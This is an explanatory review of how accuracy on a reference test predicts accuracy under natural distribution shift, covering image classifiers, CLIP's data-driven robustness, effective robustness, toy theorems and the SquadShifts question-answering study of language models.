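# Does accuracy on one test predict accuracy on another for language models as it does for vision-language models?

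## How robustness to new data is measured

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and applies them to new text, for instance to answer questions, sort messages or translate. Developers compare these models by their scores on fixed test sets. But a score of 85% on questions about Wikipedia articles measures performance on those questions, and most users will give the model other kinds of text.

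In image classification, accuracy on a familiar test set predicts accuracy on a new one fairly consistently across many models. The relationship is usually a straight line, and which line a model falls on depends on its training data. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which are trained on images paired with captions, fall on a different line from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Whether language models trained on web text behave the same way is an empirical question.

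If accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on others, a few tests are enough, and work that raises the score on a standard test will also improve accuracy on untested data. Otherwise, a clinic that sorts patient letters and a shop that sorts product reviews each need their own test, and a public ranking could put the models in the wrong order for both. The issue remains with newer models. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes modern language models as brittle on data that differs from their training data.

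### Shifts, and the tests on either side of them

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is given later. A "distribution" is the mix of examples a source produces, including their topics, writers and phrasing, and how often each appears. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes two text examples of different kinds of shift. In one, a model learns to predict ratings from Amazon reviews and is then tested on reviews by customers who were not in its training data. In the other, a model learns to detect toxic online comments and is tested on comments linked to particular demographic groups. All of these groups appear in the training data, but some only rarely, so average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is low.

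A natural shift is a shift between two collections of real, unaltered examples. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, give the example of two sets of reading questions, one about Wikipedia articles and the other about Amazon product reviews. Adding typing errors to the Wikipedia questions would produce a synthetic shift. Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. An encyclopedia and a page of customer reviews differ in more ways than anyone can list, so success against typing errors is weak evidence of success on the reviews. Some shifts fall between the two types. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of the field, has a separate category for natural text that researchers split on purpose, for example by putting all the short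 sentences in training and all the long ones in the test.

An in-distribution (ID) test uses examples from the same source as the training data, but none that the model was trained on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples of a related task from a different source. For a model trained on questions about Wikipedia passages, unused questions from the same collection are an ID test, and questions about Amazon reviews are an OOD test.

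### How a language model comes to a task

Those definitions fit a model with one training set. Language models usually have at least two, because their training comes in stages.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a corpus, which is often a large sample of the web. For example, it learns that "rude" is more likely than "triangular" to follow "The soup was cold and the waiter was". It has not yet been trained to classify restaurant reviews as good or bad.

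There are several ways to get it to do that, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the distinctions most researchers still use:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. A developer might supply 20,000 reviews, each marked positive or negative, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to fit them.
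- Zero-shot use gives the model an instruction and no examples: "Is this review positive or negative?", followed by the review. The weights stay as they were.
- In-context learning puts a few solved examples into the prompt, say five reviews with their labels, and then the review to classify. The weights again stay fixed. Brown and colleagues typically allowed between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit.

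Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean giving the model examples in the prompt, but Awadalla and colleagues also study few-shot fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights using a small number of examples.

The distinction matters for robustness because fine-tuning fits a model to one source of examples. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fitted to a narrow set may learn patterns that hold only in that set, such as a word that happens to appear with negative labels. A model given only an instruction has no such set to learn from. It can still have learned patterns peculiar to web text, and it may have been trained on the test itself, because web text sometimes includes published test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination.

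"In-distribution" (ID) is therefore a looser term for language models than for a classifier trained from scratch. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) still called the task's own training source ID for pre-trained image models, but conceded that the extra data changes what the label means. In zero-shot use there is no such source, so "ID test" is just the name for whichever test is used as the reference. "Reference test" is a more neutral name, and researchers disagree about which test to use as the reference for a model trained on the web.

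### The scatter plot

The basic tool is a scatter plot. Researchers run many models on the same two tests and plot one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The models and paired tests together are called a testbed. A testbed needs a fairly large number of models, because a trend through four points is weak evidence.

A model on the diagonal has the same accuracy on both tests, which counts as perfect robustness. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy lies 15 points below the diagonal. This reading assumes that the two tests are equally hard. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defended this assumption for their image tests by pointing out that people had checked the labels thoroughly and that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and a later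 replication of it. The assumption is often less safe for text. Questions about medical articles may be harder than questions about Wikipedia, even for people, in which case part of a model's distance from the diagonal is due to harder questions rather than a lack of robustness.

Comparing models with one another avoids much of this trouble, because every model in the plot faces the same pair of tests. The thing to look at is then the shape of the cloud of points. Older theory gives little guidance about that shape. Its guarantees have the form

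|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions,

which confines the points to a band around the diagonal. When the distributions are far apart the band is wide, and two models with the same ID accuracy could sit anywhere in it. A tight line well below the diagonal would therefore be a real discovery: OOD accuracy would be much lower than ID accuracy and still almost fully predictable from it.

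### Why the axes are stretched

Plots of this kind rarely use plain percentages. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages must stop or bend at some point. The same gain in percentage points can also represent very different improvements: ten points removes a fifth of a model's errors if it starts at 50% accuracy, but ten elevenths of them if it starts at 89%.

Logit scaling replaces an accuracy x, written as a fraction, by

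logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. The step from 50% to 60% is now 0.41 long and the step from 89% to 99% is 2.50. Probit scaling does nearly the same job with a different curve, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (written Φ⁻¹), under which 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. Miller and colleagues adopted probit scaling because the trends came out much straighter than on plain axes, and reported that the logit works similarly.

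They also offered a toy model in which the probit line follows from the mathematics. Suppose a task has two classes, and the examples of each form a round cloud in a space of d dimensions, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ. A linear classifier scores an example by its position along some direction θ. If θ has length 1, its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is simply θ·μ/σ, a ratio of signal to noise. Now let the shift multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, and push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new probit is

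(α/γ) × (old probit) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ, and therefore the last term, is close to zero. Every linear classifier then falls near the same line, with slope α/γ, regardless of how it was trained.

The argument requires the classifier to be independent of Δ. Pre-training on other data can break that condition, since the extra data may contain information about the direction of the shift, and a model that has learned it can rise above the line. This analysis uses two Gaussian distributions and doesn't apply directly to text, but it shows why the choice of architecture might matter less than the choice of data.

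### Effective robustness

A model can have the best OOD accuracy without being the most robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Under a shift, one falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model loses almost three times as many points but still has the higher OOD accuracy, mostly because it was more accurate to begin with.

Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. They fit a line to a set of baseline models on the stretched axes, use it to predict OOD accuracy, and subtract:

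effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the prediction out as

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w × logit(ID accuracy) + b,

where w is the slope of the fitted line and b its height at an ID accuracy of 50%.

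In an invented example, w = 0.9 and b = −0.6. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.648, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 65.6%. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 6.4 percentage points. At 90% ID accuracy, the prediction is 79.9%. The table applies the same baseline to the 80% model, to the pair from Taori and colleagues, and to a model exactly on the line.

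| ID accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop from ID to OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 65.6% | 8.0 points | +6.4 points |
| 80% | 75% | 65.6% | 5.0 points | +9.4 points |
| 90% | 76% | 79.9% | 14.0 points | −3.9 points |
| 90% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 10.1 points | 0 |

The drop in accuracy from ID to OOD is a poor substitute for this measure because it can shrink as models improve, even if they all stay on the line. On this baseline, an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy loses 14.4 points, while one with 90% loses 10.1.

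Effective robustness can rise even when a change makes a model worse. Suppose a new training method turns the model in the last row into the one in the first row. Effective robustness rises by 6.4 points, while accuracy on the shifted data falls by 7.9 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, and count a method as useful only when both numbers are positive.

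The result also depends on which models are in the baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to image classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet set, without special robustness training, while Awadalla and colleagues fitted theirs to fully fine-tuned language models. A value of zero means only that a model is typical of the baseline group. Small values can also be noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so an advantage of 6.4 points would probably be real, but a two-point advantage might not be.

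### Three things "the trend extends" could mean

The statement that language models follow the same trend as image models contains three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. The straight-line claim: on logit or probit axes, the ID and OOD accuracies of many language models fall close to a straight line. Models with equal ID accuracy and widely different OOD accuracy would count against it, and so would a clear bend.
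2. The model-design claim: architecture, size and training settings move a model along the line but not off it. A larger model may score higher on both tests, and its effective robustness stays near zero.
3. The corpus claim: a different pre-training corpus puts models on a different line. Two groups of models that match in everything except what they read would differ in OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy.

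The straight-line claim and the model-design claim could both hold while the corpus claim fails. All language models would then share one line regardless of the data they were trained on, so a single test score would be very informative and changing the corpus would not increase effective robustness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinctions in *LLMs on the Line*, but for the error a model makes in predicting text. They treat the shape of the curve, the influence of the model's design and the influence of its data separately.

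The corpus claim is the hardest of the three to test. Published models tend to differ in corpus, architecture and size all at once, and training matched sets from scratch is expensive. The models also have to be adapted to the task in the same way. If one group is fine-tuned and the other is given only instructions, a gap between their lines could come from the fine-tuning rather than the corpus.

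## What image models showed: the training data sets the trend

The straight-line pattern first appeared in 2018 and 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original collection steps as closely as they could. Models were less accurate on the new images, but their accuracy on the original test predicted the drop almost perfectly. A test built to copy an older one is only a mild shift, and the pattern might not have held under a larger one.

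### Hundreds of models on one line

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard classifiers, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 had trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set. The team measured fit with r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so an r² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line. The r² was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the replica of the ImageNet test; 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against odd backgrounds and from odd angles; and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

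Most of the robustness techniques left models on the trend line. Some protected well against blur or digital noise, but this protection barely carried over to natural shifts. The correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

The main exceptions were models with more training data, and even their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, was 0.23 points below the line, so the number of images can't fully explain the gains. Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32 and, in a separate experiment, reduced the number of classes. Both changes affected accuracy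 but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues extended the search to more than 3,000 trained models and other kinds of task. The table gives some of their fits on probit axes.

| Reference test | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replica | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
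| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10 and its replica, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data changed its accuracy on both tests but kept it on the same line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, two much older methods, also fell on the same line as deep networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the stored one it most resembles. It has little in common with a deep network except the training data, so this is strong evidence that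 the trend depends little on model design, at least for image classifiers trained on one source.

The wildlife models trained from scratch, however, follow their line only loosely, and a few shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, show no linear trend.

Pre-training on other data changed the trend on some tasks but not others. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pre-trained on ImageNet on three tasks. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the models scored higher on both tests but stayed on the original line. On the wildlife photos, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet photos are taken from many viewpoints, which helps with an unfamiliar camera position, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. If so, extra data moves a model off the line only when it contains something the shifted test requires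 that the task's own training set lacks.

### CLIP moves off the line

In January 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. It is trained with a contrastive loss, which is lower when an image and its own caption get similar numbers and mismatched pairs get different ones. To classify a photograph zero-shot, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the caption whose numbers are closest to those of the image.

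CLIP used this way shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. It lost about 6 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while most earlier models lost about 12. When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet using CLIP's image features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift did not rise. They also asked whether the same holds for GPT-style language models.

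Their result left open what had made CLIP robust. The model differed from earlier classifiers in its training images, training set size, loss function, and use of captions and written prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) aimed to separate these possible causes. They could set size aside because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data doesn't change effective robustness.

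To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural text. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them to create a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. They trained one group of models on the captions, the way CLIP was trained, and another on the class labels of the same images. Both groups fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

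In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues instead kept the web images and removed nearly all the language. They first trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with text. If an image's title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name, they labeled the image with that class. They then fine-tuned the network on the resulting 1.7 million labeled images.

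| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The model that had learned without captions had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. Prompts and the loss function didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or none. Captions still helped indirectly by letting developers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

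Both comparisons used models that were weak by the standards of the time. The ImageNet-Captions model, trained from scratch on the full Flickr text, reached 31.5% on ImageNet, and the two YFCC models stayed below 38%. But a result from a stronger model is consistent with both comparisons. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took an image classifier trained on Google's 300 million images, without a text network, and applied it to ImageNet by matching the two sets of class names. Its effective robustness equalled CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

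### Six web sources

Fang and colleagues had compared only two sources of images, and Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six in *Quality Not Quantity*. Their experiment is the closest image counterpart to testing language models trained on different corpora. They trained CLIP models on each source, all with a ResNet-50 image network, and varied the number of examples and the training settings, so each source produced a line instead of a single point.

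| Source | Image-text pairs | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr |
| LAION | 15 million | Web pages collected by Common Crawl |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | A stock-photo site |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Unspecified web pages |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia |

ImageNet was the reference test, and the other four tests were shifted. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings, and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others. No source did best on every test, and the carefully curated Wikipedia data did not consistently beat sources with very little filtering.

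A researcher who had tried only ImageNetV2 would have concluded that the source of the training data makes no difference. A study of language models that finds a single line could be wrong for the same reason unless it includes several kinds of shift, because any one shift may not separate models trained on different corpora.

Models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the two sources' own lines, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. Using all 30 million pairs from both sources gave nearly the same line, and gradually changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, had the same effect as mixing the data, so developers can predict a mixture's effect with little compute before training on it.

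The models were small, and 15 million pairs is under 4% of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their findings should hold at larger scale, because the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, observed that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models.

### Why sample size and training method cancel

Nguyen and colleagues also proved a theorem that reproduces this behaviour in a simple setting. In the Gaussian toy model of Miller and colleagues, the slope of the line depended only on the shift between the two tests. In the newer theorem, the training data has its own direction, so the slope can also depend on the data.

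1. Each example belongs to one of two equally likely classes, with label y = +1 or y = −1. The example itself is a list of d numbers, x = yθ + noise. The vector θ is the direction that separates the classes, and the noise in each of the d positions is independent of the rest. A number ρ measures how strong the signal is relative to the noise. The training data have direction θ and strength ρ, the reference test has θ1 and ρ1, and the shifted test has θ2 and ρ2.

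2. A linear classifier estimates θ from n training examples. Its estimate equals θ plus a random error that shrinks as n grows. A number ξ stands for the training method, and a method with a larger ξ makes larger errors.

3. The classifier multiplies each number in a test example by the matching number in its estimate, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. Because the total adds many independent terms, the central limit theorem makes it roughly normal. Accuracy is then Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

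4. Working out that ratio for the reference test gives

   Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = cos(θ1,θ) ρ1 × ρ√n / (ξ√d),

   and for the shifted test

   Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = cos(θ2,θ) ρ2 × ρ√n / (ξ√d).

The cosine is 1 when the test and the training data separate the classes in the same direction, and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

5. The factor ρ√n / (ξ√d) describes the trained classifier, so it is identical in both equations. Dividing one by the other removes it:

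   Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ [cos(θ2,θ)ρ2] / [cos(θ1,θ)ρ1] × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The fraction in square brackets is the slope of the line. It depends on the two tests and the direction of the training data, but not on n or ξ.

Suppose the training data have a cosine of 0.9 with the reference test and 0.6 with the shifted one, and that ρ1 = ρ2. The slope is then 0.6/0.9 = 0.667. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.0, so its OOD probit is 0.667, or 74.8% accuracy. With four times as many training examples, √n doubles and so do both probits. The model moves up the same line, to 97.7% ID and 90.9% OOD accuracy. If the developer instead switches to training data with a cosine of 0.9 with the reference test and 0.75 with the shifted one, the slope becomes 0.833. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then reaches 79.8% OOD, five points above the old line.

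The result for mixtures follows from the same formula. When two training sets are mixed, the resulting direction is the weighted average of their directions. The numerator and denominator of the slope are then weighted averages too, so the mixture's slope always lies between those of the two sources. For example, if two sources have equal signal length and the tests have equal ρ, a source with cosines of 0.9 (ID) and 0.6 (OOD) has a slope of 0.667, and a source with cosines of 0.6 and 0.6 has a slope of 1. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.6 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.8, which is better than the first source's but worse than the second's.

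A third theorem covers filtering, in which a developer uses an existing model to choose which examples to keep. If that model is more robust, training on the selected examples gives a better slope than training on all of them, though no better than the selecting model's own slope. The creators of LAION used an OpenAI CLIP model in roughly this way, to discard images that matched their captions poorly. Nguyen and colleagues say their theorem does not fully justify the practice.

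Several of the assumptions may not fit text generation. The theorem assumes two labels, so all its lines cross at 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing when the answer must be written from scratch. The theorem's classifier is linear and works on fixed inputs, whereas a language model builds its own internal features. There is also no obvious way to measure the angle between two text corpora. The assumption of independent noise is hard to defend too, because the words of a passage depend heavily on one another, and without enough independence the central limit theorem may not apply. The classifier also learns the task from labelled examples, which a language model doesn't do when it is given only an instruction.

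The line could still hold for text. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the best image models are far from linear, yet their accuracies still fall on lines. The theorem gives a reason to expect the corpus to matter more than the model's design, but it does not guarantee a straight line for any real system.

### Fine-tuning wears the advantage away

CLIP's advantage depended on using it without further training. Andreassen and colleagues took image models pre-trained on large datasets, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. On ImageNetV2 it had vanished by the end, while on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R some of it remained. Models trained from random weights never had a comparable peak.

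Accuracy on both the ID and the OOD test kept rising meanwhile, so the models lost only their lead over ordinary ones.

Larger and more varied pre-training data gave a higher peak. At that peak, the models also made different mistakes from standard ImageNet models, and the best of them correctly classified 10% of the images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that varied pre-training had exposed the models to kinds of images that are rare in the fine-tuning data.

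They tried several ways to keep the advantage, and none worked. One was to mix pre-training images into the fine-tuning data, in case the model was losing its advantage by forgetting them. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 normally cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. With ImageNet images mixed in, accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness was no higher, so forgetting the old task does not seem to explain the lost advantage.

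Fine-tuning CLIP can even lower its raw accuracy on some shifted tests. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports results for one CLIP model before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, and with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | After fine-tuning | With WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
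| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on renditions. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose, but effective robustness, the margin above the accuracy predicted from ImageNet, fell. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 on logit axes. It predicts 55.5% for the zero-shot model, which scored 61.9%, or 6.4 points higher. It predicts 70.4% for the fine-tuned model, which scored only 0.2 points higher. WiSE-FT keeps a 1.2-point advantage.

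This complicates testing whether the pretraining corpus sets the trend in language models. If researchers take models pretrained on different corpora, fine-tune them on the same labelled examples, and find that they all fall on one line, the choice of corpus may never have mattered, or fine-tuning may have erased its effect.

### Newer vision-language models

Later work on CLIP confirms the main finding. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared models with five network designs and six pre-training sets, some much larger than those Nguyen and colleagues used. For every design, zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness. Fine-tuning reduced the advantage, but some of it remained for almost all the pre-training sets. Andreassen and colleagues had also found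 some robustness left on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, two of the five shifts Crabbé and colleagues averaged over, so the results are compatible. The size of CLIP's advantage depends on using ImageNet as the reference test, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that the advantage is largely confined to natural shifts.

More recent studies have changed the explanation for CLIP's position. "Diverse training data" could mean that CLIP learned something general from varied photographs, or that its training data already included sketches and paintings like those in the tests. To separate these possibilities, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). At least 7.9% of LAION, or about 16 million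 images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone.

This model kept its effective robustness on shifts between kinds of photograph but lost much of it on renditions. Earlier work had removed only near-copies of test images from the training data, leaving millions of other drawings and paintings, and found that CLIP still did well. The training data do set the trend, as Fang and colleagues found, partly because web data contain the "shifted" domain. A controlled study from the following year, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), found that CLIP needs a variety of domains in training before it can handle a new one.

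The same overlap affects tests built from artificial distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression damage, so standard corruption tests are no longer OOD for models trained on those images. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores that had bunched together on the older test spread out widely on the new one, though the best models still matched or beat the best human participants.

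Two papers from early 2026 test newer systems. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's usual transformer with Mamba, a different architecture, and argues that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. This may not contradict the claim about model design, because the evidence is raw accuracy, mainly on a single test, and a better architecture can raise OOD accuracy while the model stays on the same line. *OODBench* (2026) tests large vision-language models that answer questions about images, including Llama and Qwen models. On street scenes, all of them scored significantly lower on the harder shifted images than on the ID images, so the gap persists in these larger models. But the models differ in image network, language model and training data all at once, so we can't tell from their scores whether the training data still determine which line a model falls on.

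## Question answering: 350 language models on 16 datasets

Language researchers first ran an experiment of this kind on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which pairs more than 100,000 questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. Teams had been entering models on SQuAD's public leaderboard since 2016, and by 2020 the best scored more than 40 points above the original baseline. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) asked how much of that progress carried over to new questions. Miller's study of image models came a year later.

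### The same recipe on four kinds of text

Other researchers had already tried SQuAD models on other question-answering datasets, and scores had fallen. But those datasets differ from SQuAD in who wrote the questions and under what instructions, as well as in the text. Even people score about 10 points differently on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a set about CNN articles. Miller and colleagues wanted to change the text and nothing else. They repeated SQuAD's original procedure, partly with its creators' own code, on four sources:

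- 48 Wikipedia articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD had used, none of them in SQuAD's training or development data, in their wording of mid-2016
- 797 New York Times articles from 2015
- 1,969 Reddit posts from January 2016
- 1,909 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products

They chose passages to match SQuAD's in length. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote and answered up to five questions per passage, and at least two other workers also answered each question. The interface, instructions, time limit and pay (adjusted for inflation) were the same as SQuAD's. The four sets, now known together as SquadShifts, have about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each.

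The usual score on SQuAD is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. In one of the New York Times passages, a man recalls that his family "could almost field a full baseball team", and a question asks which sport he means. The reference answer is "baseball". Suppose a model answers "a full baseball team". The scoring script drops articles and punctuation, which leaves three words, one of them correct. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, here 1/3. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, here 1. Then

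F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. A model's F1 is its average score over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Under exact match, a stricter score, this answer would get zero.

Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets. SQuAD requires entrants to upload the model itself, so each one ran with its original settings. To compare the models with humans, the researchers practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The table shows drops in F1 points from the original SQuAD test, and its last two columns describe the line fitted to the models' scores on probit axes.

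| New test set | Average model drop | Human drop | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The models score much lower on the Reddit and Amazon datasets than on SQuAD, but their SQuAD scores predict the size of the drop. A version of BiDAF, a 2016 network designed for this task, fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon. BERT-Large, a pre-trained transformer from Google, fell from 92.7 to 80.8, and XLNet-123, a later one, from 94.9 to 85.7. The drop shrinks from 21 points to 9, yet all three models lie close to one line relating SQuAD scores to Amazon scores. Since BiDAF has no large pre-trained network, pre-training seems to have raised BERT's scores on both datasets without changing the relationship between them.

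People also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, where the kind of text hadn't changed. Almost all of their loss on Reddit and Amazon could therefore come from slightly noisier questions and answers rather than the change of text.

### Had the old test worn out?

After four years of competition, scores on the original test could have become unreliable. When researchers keep whatever changes raise their score on one fixed set of questions, some of those changes may help only on those questions. This adaptive overfitting would inflate the newest models' scores most, and the scatter plot would flatten at the top.

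Scores on the new Wikipedia questions rose in a straight line with scores on the old ones, and 95% of the models were within 2.7 points of their original score. The gap grows a little, from 0.7 points for the older BiDAF to 2.7 for XLNet. This is probably because the highest achievable score is slightly lower on the new set, rather than because of mild overfitting. Human readers also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been tuned to the old test.

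The method can also detect overfitting. Miller and colleagues plotted scores on SQuAD's public development set against scores on its hidden test set, and the three models that did not fit the line had all trained on the development set.

### Are the new questions just harder?

The human results make this unlikely, but Miller and colleagues also checked it directly. They sorted questions by type of answer, such as a person, a number or a place, and calculated how many points each model would lose if only the mix of types had changed. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of two to three points, but the actual loss was 14. Repeating the calculation with a measure of how differently the question and answer are phrased predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Sorting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing, although questions that need world knowledge to match different wordings were more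 than twice as common in the Reddit and Amazon samples as in the SQuAD sample. Removing badly formed questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point.

So nobody knows exactly what about a product review costs the models 17 points.

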